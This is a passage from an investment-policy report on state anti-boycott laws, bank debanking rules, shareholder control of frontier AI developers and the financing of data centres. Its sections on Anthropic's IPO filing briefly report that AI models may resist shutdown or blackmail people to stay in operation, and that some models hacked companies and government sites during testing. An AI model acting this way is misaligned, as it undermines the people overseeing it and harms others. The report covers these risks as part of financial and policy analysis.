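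On 4 February 2026 Judge Alan Albright struck the law down. *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law* (Duckworth, Huber and Pierce, 2026) describes his two main objections. First, the law violated the constitutional protection of free speech, because its definition of a boycott included "any action" intended to penalise fossil fuel companies, which could cover speeches and membership of campaign groups. Second, the law was too vague for a firm to know whether it was complying. The comptroller had listed firms that said they had ordinary business reasons for their decisions, without explaining why he did not believe them.

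Texas appealed, and on 29 May the Fifth Circuit suspended Albright's order in a single sentence, without deciding whether the law is constitutional (*American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, 2026). The state then resumed enforcement, including against bond underwriters, according to the Bond Buyer's *Texas again enforcing law targeting fossil fuel boycotters*. *5th Circ. Pushes Texas To Explain ESG Energy Boycott Law* (Brewer, 2026) reports that when the judges heard the appeal on 5 November, they told Texas that there "seems to be an arbitrariness" in the law.

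Elsewhere, opponents of such laws have mostly won. A federal court blocked Missouri's rules on ethical investment advice in August 2024. That October, in *Keenan v. Russ*, a court ruled against Oklahoma's fossil fuel law, which is nearly identical to SB 13. In April 2026 the state's supreme court struck the law down as applied to the public employees' pension fund. The 2024 ruling rested on Oklahoma's constitution, so it offers little guidance to courts in Texas.

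None of these rulings covered the Texas firearms law, and no court appears to have struck it down. It would probably survive even if SB 13 did not, because it lacks the phrase about "any action" that worried Albright most and counts only refusing or ending business as discrimination. But Albright also found "refusing to deal with" too vague, and the firearms law uses similar words.

### The federal order on fair banking

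*Executive Order 14331*, which the White House issued on 7 August 2025, covers more industries than the Texas laws. It directs regulators to act against "politicized or unlawful debanking", which includes restricting a customer's loans or other financial services because of lawful business activities that the bank "disfavors for political reasons". The order does not mention the weapons industry, but making cluster munitions or nuclear missiles is lawful in the United States. Refusing Lockheed Martin a loan because of its Trident missiles would therefore meet the definition if the bank's reason was political. The order does not specify whether a moral objection to a weapon is political.

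The order has limited legal force. It gives companies no right to sue, and regulators may punish a bank only for violating an existing law. One law it cites, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and religion, but not on the basis of a customer's line of business. The order also concerns services to customers, so it does not seem to apply to a fund that chooses not to own a company's shares.

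The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints against the nine largest. National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* describes the findings, published on 14 October 2026. The OCC's report gives six examples of industries whose access to services the banks had restricted, including firearms, coal, tobacco and Arctic oil. Military weapons are not among them, though the OCC notes that its list is incomplete. The firearms finding seems to be about the civilian market, since an earlier OCC report, quoted in a letter from the gun lobby NRA-ILA, mentions "assault- or military-style weapons for civilian use".

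The OCC did not claim that the banks had necessarily broken the law, according to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities”* (2026), but it may consider a bank's record on debanking when the bank applies for a licence. All nine banks have adopted or revised policies on fair access. In April 2026 the OCC and another regulator stopped assessing banks on "reputation risk", the danger that a controversial customer will damage a bank's good name. A bank can still consider this risk itself, but it can no longer cite its supervisor's assessment as a reason to exclude a customer.

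The OCC attributes the banks' restrictions partly to shareholder resolutions and activist campaigns, and describes how the restrictions spread as banks tried not to stand out from their peers. This gives campaigners some encouragement, since the OCC had no reason to exaggerate their influence. But it also found that exceptions to the policies preserved lucrative relationships, while small businesses may have suffered most. A large arms company is the kind of customer for which a bank would make an exception.

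The OCC also credits state laws, such as Florida's, with changing the banks' policies. Florida's law forbids banks from refusing customers because of their line of business unless they apply a measurable, impartial standard of risk. It seems to protect missile manufacturers as well as gun shops.

| Rule | Target | Makers of military weapons | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas firearms law, 2021 | Public contractors that refuse gun or ammunition companies | Covers military guns and ammunition; probably not bombs or missiles | In force |
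| Texas fossil fuel law (SB 13), 2021 | Financial firms that "boycott" energy companies | Not covered | Struck down, but enforced during the appeal |
| Oklahoma fossil fuel law, 2022 | Same | Not covered | Struck down as applied to the public employees' pension fund |
| Florida fair-access law | Banks that refuse customers without a measurable risk | Covered, though not by name | In force |
| Federal order, 2025 | Banks that refuse lawful businesses for political reasons | Covered, though not by name | In force; companies cannot sue under it |

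None of these rules could have stopped Norway's oil fund from selling Caterpillar, a sale that Washington opposed by diplomatic means.

### What Texas borrowers paid

Five of the largest underwriters of municipal bonds left the Texas market after the two 2021 laws took effect. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2022) uses their departure to measure what the laws cost. It compares towns, school districts and other public borrowers that had relied on the five banks with borrowers that had mostly used others. If the remaining banks could easily replace the five, borrowing costs should have moved together in the two groups.

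Borrowers that had relied on the departed banks paid more afterwards, and fewer banks bid when borrowers auctioned their bonds. Garrett and Ivanov estimate that Texas borrowers will pay an extra $300 million to $500 million in interest on the $31.8 billion they borrowed in the first eight months. That is 0.9 to 1.6 percent of the amount borrowed over the life of the bonds, or roughly 9 to 16 basis points a year if the bonds last ten years on average.

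The study covers only a short period, and the cost should fall if other banks expand or those that left return. It also can't separate the effects of the firearms law from those of the fossil fuel law, because both took effect on the same day.

The result also helps in judging exclusion, since Texas had in effect created a boycott of its own public borrowers. The departure of five underwriters raised borrowing costs by 16 basis points, about as much as the standard model predicts when investors with 80 percent of all money shun weapons producers' shares. Most of the borrowers were unlikely to default, and other banks were willing to serve them. As with coal, losing a bank seems to hurt more than losing a shareholder, although the increase would not have stopped a school district from building a school.

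### Whose money and whose choice

Supporters of the state laws argue that fund managers should not pursue politics with other people's money. This argument is persuasive when the money belongs to workers in a default pension fund, who did not choose the manager and may never learn how it votes their shares. A few firms manage money for millions of such workers, and nobody elected those firms to decide which weapons the country should have. The argument is less persuasive when a bank declines to lend its own money or when savers have asked for the exclusion.

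Judge James Ho, one of the three appeal judges who suspended Albright's order, defended the Texas laws in a separate opinion. He thinks SB 13 is "about spending, not speech", because firms can still criticise oil companies even if Texas refuses to hire them. He compared the law with federal rules that deny public money to schools that discriminate by race or sex. The comparison is weak on policy grounds, because a coal company that loses a lender is not in a similar position to a pupil turned away from school. It is stronger as an argument about free speech, and another federal appeal court accepted similar reasoning in a 2022 case about boycotts of Israel.

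Opponents reply that these laws make pension funds divest for political reasons, which is what the laws' supporters accuse fund managers of doing. They point to the Texas pension funds that sold billions of dollars of holdings, bought with teachers' retirement savings, because of the comptroller's list. Defenders of SB 13 can say that pensioners come first, because the law excuses a fund from selling if that would breach its fiduciary duty, but no such exception protects the taxpayers who pay the higher interest on municipal bonds.

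Ho wrote that state officials are "allowed to boycott those who boycott others". If a public body may choose its banks on this basis, a city council could also refuse to hire a bank for lending to cluster munition producers.

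## Shareholder pressure on frontier AI developers

A pension fund that objects to what a frontier AI developer is doing can sell its shares, but it has almost no chance of changing the company by voting them. Founders or a foundation control OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Meta, and investors have been eager to put money into these companies anyway.

### Who owns and controls the developers

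Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Another $26 billion came from technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet.

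The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one special share that always has 50.1 percent of the votes, however many other shares the company issues. According to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). But if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, so outsiders could decide the matter. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement.

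Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than its founders, elects four of the company's seven directors, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus Anthropic filed with the American securities regulator. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they can replace directors until a majority of the board is willing to dismiss him.

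The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is sceptical of the trust as a check. He points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. None of them made a career in AI, though they may be good at asking hard questions.

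OpenAI is still privately held. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic has the same legal form. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and held about 26 percent of the shares after the change, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. Later funding rounds have diluted both stakes.

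OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, so the public can't yet read its prospectus. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he cited the work still needed on safety. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company could be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026).

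| Developer | Shares | Who has control | Large outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | Microsoft, SoftBank |
| Anthropic | Listed November 2026 | Founders have 50.1% of votes; trust elects most directors | Amazon, Google (no votes) |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Listed June 2026 | Elon Musk | Alphabet, among others |
| Google (Alphabet) | Listed | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | Large fund managers |
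| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of votes | Large fund managers |

Anthropic's two largest outside investors cannot take part in these votes either. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives Amazon's stake as 14.7 percent and Google's as 13.7 percent, all in non-voting shares. Both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic. According to Zvi, Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses the computing power. An investor that is also a supplier earns more when Anthropic trains larger models, so it is unlikely to support anyone who wants Anthropic to slow down.

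### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing spends 93 pages on risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist being shut down, and models that blackmail people to stay in operation. If Anthropic uses its models to build their successors, flaws could pass from one generation to the next and be hard to find. New models might also arrive too quickly for the company to test them properly.

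Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list does not prove that a company is cautious. Zvi complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He also reads it as notice to shareholders that Anthropic will not slow the general pace of development unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research.

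Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing, when he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions are compatible, since a company can delay a model it considers unsafe without slowing down for any other reason, but Anthropic decides for itself when it is confident enough.

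According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the filing also warns that Anthropic's public purpose may lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities. A shareholder who later complains about lost profits will have trouble claiming not to have known of this risk.

Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, a right that shareholders of ordinary companies lack. They need to hold shares worth $2 million, which is a small stake for a large pension fund. However, directors meet their duty if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and chose something that a person of sound judgement could approve, so they would lose only in an extreme case. Shareholders who think the board cares too little about profit can use the same right.

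### Shareholder proposals on AI

American rules let small shareholders put proposals on the ballot at a listed company's annual meeting. The result is usually advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority. At Meta, no proposal can win a majority if Zuckerberg objects, because the other shareholders have only about 39 percent of the votes. Support among those shareholders is therefore a better measure of what investors think than the overall result.

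In 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk of their AI tools spreading misinformation. Fewer than a fifth of the votes at each company supported the proposal, but Arjuna estimated support among outside shareholders at roughly half. At a company with one vote per share, that much support would have seriously embarrassed the board.

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its vote results need no such adjustment. Arjuna's proposal on misinformation received about 21 percent of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023. A year later, a proposal for a report on where Microsoft gets its AI training data received about 36 percent. At Apple, a trade union federation's proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines received about 37 percent in February 2024.

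These are respectable results for first attempts, but in every proposal the shareholders asked only for reports. They didn't ask any company to stop training a model, accept outside inspectors, or delay a release until it had met some standard. Many fund managers will support more disclosure because it helps them value the company, but we can't infer that they would vote to limit what it builds.

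Getting a proposal to a vote has also become harder. Companies used to ask the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot. In November 2025 the staff said it would stop answering most such requests for the coming season. A company can now omit a proposal without risking an objection from the staff, and a shareholder who wants to challenge the omission has to go to court.

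At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent also applies to shareholder proposals, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The company has insulated itself from investors, both those who want it to go faster and those who want it to be more careful, so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity. Someone who trusts the founders may consider this a good arrangement, because investors with real power would probably have used it mostly to demand growth.

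OpenAI's history supports that worry. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had not accused him of neglecting safety, so the dispute was not simply between safety and profit. But in this case, the best-known one of investors putting pressure on a frontier developer, they defended the chief executive against the board meant to supervise him.

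### Investor statements and sales

Some investors have published what they expect from companies that use AI. In 2023, Norges Bank, which manages Norway's oil fund, asked boards to take responsibility for AI, be open about how their companies use it and manage its risks. These expectations give the fund a basis for questioning companies and voting its shares, but they don't set any limit that a developer could break.

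In 2026 investors had much stronger reasons to object. AI models had hacked companies and broken into government websites during testing, and OpenAI had held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Yet no large investor appears to have sold its shares in a frontier developer, or publicly refused to invest in one, on safety grounds. Some may have declined quietly, since investors rarely announce that they have turned down a private funding round. The prominent calls for a coordinated slowdown came from the companies' heads.

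Several large pension funds reduced their exposure to AI that year for financial reasons. World Journal's *美股太貴、AI持股太集中 大型退休基金紛紛減碼*, which relays a Financial Times survey, names the Australian Retirement Trust, La Caisse in Quebec and Britain's People's Pension. All three held a smaller proportion of American shares than their benchmark indices because they considered the shares expensive and the market too dependent on a few technology companies. The People's Pension had cut American shares from 53 to 49 percent of its global share portfolio since the end of 2025, compared with 64 percent in the index.

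Campaigners could not fairly count these sales as a success, because the funds will presumably buy again when prices fall, regardless of how the models behave. Still, the sales show that a large fund can give these companies much less weight than the index does without breaching its duties, if it has a financial reason.

Safety could become such a reason. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher quoted by the Los Angeles Times, thinks misbehaving models matter to investors because they may stop a company from growing. A trustee could sell because another serious incident might lead to lawsuits or a forced shutdown. But an investor with this motive will buy the shares again if the company finds a way to avoid the losses, even if the danger to everyone else remains.

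### The proposal on autonomous weapons

Weapons exclusions have come close to covering AI in one case. In 2020 the committee reviewing the ethical rules of Norway's oil fund proposed adding lethal autonomous weapons to the list of products that lead to exclusion. These weapons select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. The committee thought they belonged with the other weapons that violate fundamental humanitarian principles.

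The government left autonomous weapons out when it revised the guidelines in 2021, and the interim guidelines of 2025 omit them too. No treaty bans these weapons, and governments have not agreed on how to define them. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles also acts without waiting for a person, and few people want to ban it. If the guidelines had covered autonomous weapons, the Council on Ethics would have had to decide for itself which weapons qualified.

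The proposal would probably not have covered a company like OpenAI even if the government had accepted it. A general-purpose model that helps to steer a drone also writes emails and computer code, so it would be hard to classify as a key component. A developer would be more likely to be excluded if it adapted a model for a particular weapon. The company that builds the drone would be the simplest to target.

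Developers' own policies on weapons have moved in both directions. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic set this limit through a customer contract, without an exclusion list. An investor who wants to keep AI out of such weapons might do better to ask developers to write similar limits into their contracts than to wait for a treaty.

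The criterion covers only one use of AI. It would not address a model that escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a pathogen, although the most alarming passages in Anthropic's prospectus are about dangers of that kind.

### What an exclusion rule for AI would have to define

A bank that wants to avoid cluster munitions can start from the definition in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which sets weight limits and lists exemptions. There is no agreed forbidden product in AI. An investor could exclude every company that trains models above a certain size, but that would treat careful and reckless developers alike and give neither a reason to improve.

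Investors could instead judge conduct, for example by excluding any developer that releases a model that has failed the developer's own safety tests, or that refuses to admit outside evaluators. This would reward OpenAI for holding back its model. However, the evidence would come largely from the companies, and a rule based on a company's own tests would give it a reason to make those tests easier. The Council on Ethics could draw on reports from journalists and campaign groups, but few outsiders can see what happens inside an AI laboratory.

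Conduct rules also need someone willing to apply them to very large companies, which Norway's government was not in 2025.

A second difference is that a weapons group can often give up the product. Hanwha sold its cluster munitions business for a tiny fraction of the group's value. Alphabet and Meta could in principle stop training frontier models and rely on advertising, but investors expect much of their future growth to come from AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have no other business, so leaving the industry would mean closing down. They could realistically meet only demands about how they build and release their models.

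### The companies' weight in the index

The ten largest holdings of Norway's oil fund, mostly technology companies, make up more than 20 percent of its share portfolio. That is over $320 billion, if about 70 percent of the fund is in shares. All the weapons producers that the fund excludes are small by comparison.

Other index investors are in a similar position. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla made up about 30 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, at the end of July 2026, according to Dünya's *Dev fonlar ABD hisselerini azaltıyor*. Since American shares are 64 percent of the world index, these seven companies make up roughly a fifth of it. Not all of them train frontier models, but a rule that also covered suppliers of chips and computing power would apply to most of them.

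If a fund excludes a fifth of the index and the excluded shares return 20 percentage points more than the rest in a year, the fund falls 4 percentage points behind the index. With the same gap in returns, excluding a cluster munition producer that makes up 0.1 percent of the index would leave the fund 0.02 points behind. For the oil fund's shares, 4 points would be about $64 billion. Few managers would keep their jobs after several years of such shortfalls.

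In theory, the companies' size also makes exclusion more powerful. The standard formula gives a rise of about 2.5 basis points in their cost of capital, assuming that they make up 20 percent of the market, their returns have a correlation of 0.9 with the rest, investors with a tenth of all money refuse to hold them, and the market premium is 6 percent. That is seven times the rise for weapons producers when the same share of money is withheld, but it would have little effect on a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

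Under a narrower exclusion, a fund that refused to buy Anthropic's shares would still own part of the company through any shares it held in Amazon or Alphabet. At the IPO's expected price range, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about 5 percent of Amazon's market value, so a fund with $1 billion in Amazon indirectly held about $50 million of Anthropic. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 may soon have to buy Anthropic itself, since the company can qualify for the index after 15 trading days.

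### Whether the developers need reluctant investors

Refusing to buy should matter most in a sale like Anthropic's IPO, where nearly all the money from the new shares went to the company. If many investors had stayed away, Anthropic would have had to accept a lower price or sell fewer shares. Instead, demand exceeded supply, despite 93 pages of warnings to buyers. Anthropic raised the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million and set the price above the range it had first announced. The shares opened 34 percent above that price.

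Anthropic's private rounds had gone just as well, so it could easily have replaced any European pension fund that refused to invest. Zvi notes that it had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and had spent very little of it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists billions from Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and from investment firms such as ICONIQ, Coatue and Sequoia. Amazon has promised up to $20 billion more, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

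This could change. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, while its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Only $70 billion of the commitments falls due within a year, and Anthropic's cash at the end of September plus the proceeds of the listing are more than three times that amount. If revenue later grows too slowly to pay for the rest, Anthropic will have to raise money again, perhaps from less enthusiastic people. The lenders to data centres may then matter more than shareholders.

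### Conditions in private deals

Before a private funding round closes, a large investor can withhold its money until the company accepts its terms. The investor doesn't need a majority of votes if the company wants the money. Investors have used this power on OpenAI, though not to improve safety. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October.

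The safety conditions in that restructuring came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged it in court. OpenAI accepted several of their demands. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, and on questions of safety and security the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. These commitments are more concrete than any requested in a shareholder proposal. The attorneys general obtained them because OpenAI needed their consent once, by a certain date, and could not get it from anyone else.

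A single investor can rarely make a developer accept safety conditions. If one fund requires outside safety inspections, the developer can raise the same sum from another fund that doesn't. Several of the largest investors would have to agree on the requirement beforehand, and many of them sell the developer chips or computing power. None of the companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately in November is known to have asked for a safety commitment.

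Some people who worry about AI have invested in developers to gain influence. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An early investor can help choose which founders get started, which probably gives more influence than a vote at an annual meeting years later. But Tallinn also helped create another competitor, and it's hard to know whether that made the world safer.

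Selling achieves the least for an ordinary pension fund, because the fund gives up its right to question the company and barely affects the share price. Shareholder votes at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic can show what outsiders think but can't bind anyone. Votes at Microsoft and Amazon may be more useful, because no single shareholder controls either company and both supply AI developers with computing power. Their shareholders could ask them to write safety terms into those supply contracts. OpenAI's listing will offer another opportunity if large investors tell the company before the sale what they want in the prospectus. The demand for Anthropic's shares suggests that OpenAI could ignore most of these investors and still sell its shares.

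## Lenders to AI data centres

Anthropic had more buyers for its shares than it needed, but the data centres that AI developers rent depend heavily on borrowed money. In October and November 2026, many lenders became more reluctant to finance these data centres. They reportedly worried about repayment, and none is known to have cited AI safety.

### How data centres raise money

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a campus with 200 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 2,000 racks of AI chips, at $8.2 billion. The building accounts for $2.2 billion of this, the power supply for $0.4 billion and the computing equipment for $5.6 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not support borrowing on a large scale alone, so they rent from companies with better credit. A typical project goes through these steps:

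1. The builder sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that will own the data centre and borrow against it. If the project fails, lenders can usually take the data centre but not the builder's other property.
2. The vehicle signs a lease with a tenant. This may be a large technology company, an AI developer, or a specialised computing firm that fills the building with chips and rents them to a developer.
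3. If lenders doubt that the tenant will keep paying, a stronger company provides a backstop, a promise to pay the rent or the debt if the tenant does not.
4. Banks lend to the vehicle or underwrite its bonds. Debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the building and power supply, and the owners put in the rest. Many loans pay out in instalments as the work proceeds.
5. The banks sell much of the debt to insurers, pension funds and private credit funds, which are investment funds that make loans. They may also pay an insurer to bear part of the risk. Either way, they can then lend again without holding too much of one industry's debt.

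Anthropic relies on other companies to back its leases. The chipmaker Broadcom has promised to cover Anthropic's leases of its equipment, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. *The AI infrastructure financing loop*, a blog post that relays a Bloomberg report, describes a $35 billion loan to equip five data centres with chips for Anthropic, with Google guaranteeing the lease payments.

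Loans to AI data centres sometimes last longer than the customer contracts behind them. In August 2026 CoreWeave, a specialised computing firm, borrowed $2.6 billion through a vehicle called CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V. Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) reports that the loan lasts five years and the contracts behind it about three on average. For about the last two years of the loan, the lenders are relying on CoreWeave to find new customers for ageing chips.

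### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta's Hyperion campus will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion. Meta owned the whole project at first, then sold 80 percent to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint vehicle, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from outside investors, so debt supplied about nine-tenths of the funding. At 6.58 percent, interest comes to almost $1.8 billion a year.

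The bonds mature in 2049, but Meta did not want to commit to one site for so long. It agreed to five successive four-year leases starting in 2029 and can give up all or part of the campus at each renewal. If it does, the vehicle puts that property up for sale, and Meta pays any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. If the minimum were $20 billion and the best offer were $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion. Because of this promise, Standard & Poor's rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

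Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed directly at a rate at least one percentage point lower, saving more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds. He thinks Meta accepted the higher cost to keep the debt out of its accounts, because investors value it as a software company rather than an owner of expensive buildings. The investors' best chance to demand other terms, such as outside inspection of Meta's models, was before they handed over the $27 billion. But Meta could have refused and borrowed directly at the lower rate.

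### Borrowing in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend $801 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $416 billion in 2025. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), which draws on a later version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, reports that the 2026 figure is $93 billion more than their operations will bring in. In 2025 they had cash left over after this spending.

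By early December, AI-related borrowing in 2026 had passed $500 billion, according to CNA. The large technology companies had raised $279 billion of that by selling bonds, more than two and a half times their total for 2025. The remaining $220 billion or so came from other borrowers, including chipmakers, specialised computing firms and individual data-centre projects.

AI developers seem to have borrowed much less in their own names. Anthropic has issued notes that convert into shares, but its largest obligations are contracts for computing power. It must pay at least $417 billion under these contracts whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The suppliers can borrow against these commitments.

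The true total is probably higher than $500 billion, because most debt for data centres comes from bank loans and private credit, and little information about them is public. Leases are another gap, since the large technology companies have committed to about $970 billion in lease payments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets. Economists quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Tap Private Credit to Fuel AI Growth* call such arrangements "shadow borrowing". They note that banks also provide funding lines to the vehicles, so a bank could stay out of the bond sales and still finance the projects. If campaigners published a list of lenders, as PAX does for nuclear weapons, it would miss much of this money.

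### Lenders pull back

Around the start of November, Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reported on conversations with more than 30 bankers, fund managers and others involved in data-centre deals. All of them said that raising money had become significantly harder than a few months before. At least 18 financings by riskier borrowers had yields of 10 percent or more. Even the highest-rated data-centre bonds yielded closer to 7 percent, up from less than 5 percent at the beginning of the year.

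One of the expensive deals was a $5 billion loan to Volta Infrastructure, a specialised computing firm. According to *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026), the loan was for a project in Norway backed by Anthropic. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer investors a steeper discount and more interest, which pushed the yield above 11 percent.

The head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was approaching the limit of what it could lend to the sector. It could free capacity for new loans by selling existing ones or passing on their risk, but this could take five months. Some insurers had said months earlier that they were at or near their own limits. SGGP, a Vietnamese newspaper relaying a report by The Information, reports that Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui (SMBC) and Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG) had become more cautious,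 and that banks were examining loans more closely even when Google or Anthropic guaranteed them.

Cancellation rights were a major reason. A hedge fund turned down a deal after discovering that the customer could back out if the project ran more than three months late. Oracle had also alarmed lenders by giving notice that it might defer payments if a huge data centre in New Mexico was delayed. A tenant who can't be sure the building will open on time highly values the right to leave, but if the tenant does leave, the lender may have a half-finished building and no rent.

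Lenders also doubted that the chips would hold their value. In *ثورة الذكاء الاصطناعي تحدث تحولاً عالمياً.. لكن تكلفتها باهظة*, Rosner-Uddin, Muir and colleagues report that Carlos Mendez, whose investment firm has repeatedly refused to lend against chips, compares such lending to financing a fax machine on the eve of email. Doubts about revenue were at least as serious. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* reports Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation that the AI industry will need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return on the investment. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning around $100 billion a year.

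None of the lenders in these reports said they were holding back because AI might be dangerous. Their closest concern was that local opposition could stop a project halfway through construction. That concern was reasonable, since Mondaq reports that local and state opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But it is about the site, and lenders would be just as concerned whatever the computers were used for.

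The table shows the rise in spreads (the extra yield investors demand over a safe benchmark) in the three months to early December. Figures for groups and for companies with several bonds are medians.

| Borrower | Rise in spread, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Black Pearl Compute, landlord to Amazon | 0.61 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
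| Oracle | 1.78 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, leased to CoreWeave | 2.90 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 |

For comparison, the standard model of exclusion predicts that if investors with half of all money refused to own weapons producers' shares, the producers' cost of capital would rise by only 0.03 percentage points. Shares and bonds are not strictly comparable, but fear of losing money clearly had a much larger effect on data centres than an ethical boycott is likely to have.

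Lending continued, though. On 25 November the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 70 percent chance of default within five years, and one of the company's bonds yielded 18 percent. Yet The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week* reports that its bankers were discussing a rate of only 7 to 7.5 percent on a new loan, because the loan was secured by chips and backed by a contract with Meta. Five days later, according to Whitcombe's *Core Scientific $1.125 billion AI data center loan*, Morgan Stanley and MUFG arranged a $4.3 billion loan for CoreWeave, apparently the same one. MUFG, one of the banks that had reportedly become cautious, was evidently still willing to lend when a strong company stood behind the payments.

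### One customer behind many loans

A bank that lends to three data centres in three states has done little to spread its risk if all three depend on rent from the same AI developer. Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su studied this problem in a November 2026 working paper, which Market Business News summarises. They mapped the payments that AI companies owed one another in mid-2026 and modelled an expansion in which debt paid for nearly 60 percent of the cost.

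They then modelled what would happen if AI turned out much less productive than expected, without estimating how likely that is. In one version, a company that received less from its customers also paid less to its own suppliers and lenders. Private losses were roughly 30 percent lower in another version that removed these knock-on effects between the key companies. They also found that existing projects have a good deal of shareholders' money to absorb losses before lenders lose money.

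Because of these links, a few large lenders could affect many data centres by imposing a condition on one important tenant. But a developer that slowed down for safety could cause trouble for many lenders at once, and they would have a strong common reason to object.

### Adding a safety condition to a loan

A covenant is a condition in a loan contract that gives the lender specified rights if the borrower breaches it. Most covenants protect repayment, for example by requiring the borrower's income to remain at least 1.1 times its debt payments. A safety covenant could require a developer to have an outside evaluator test each new model before release, or to report serious incidents to its lenders within a few days.

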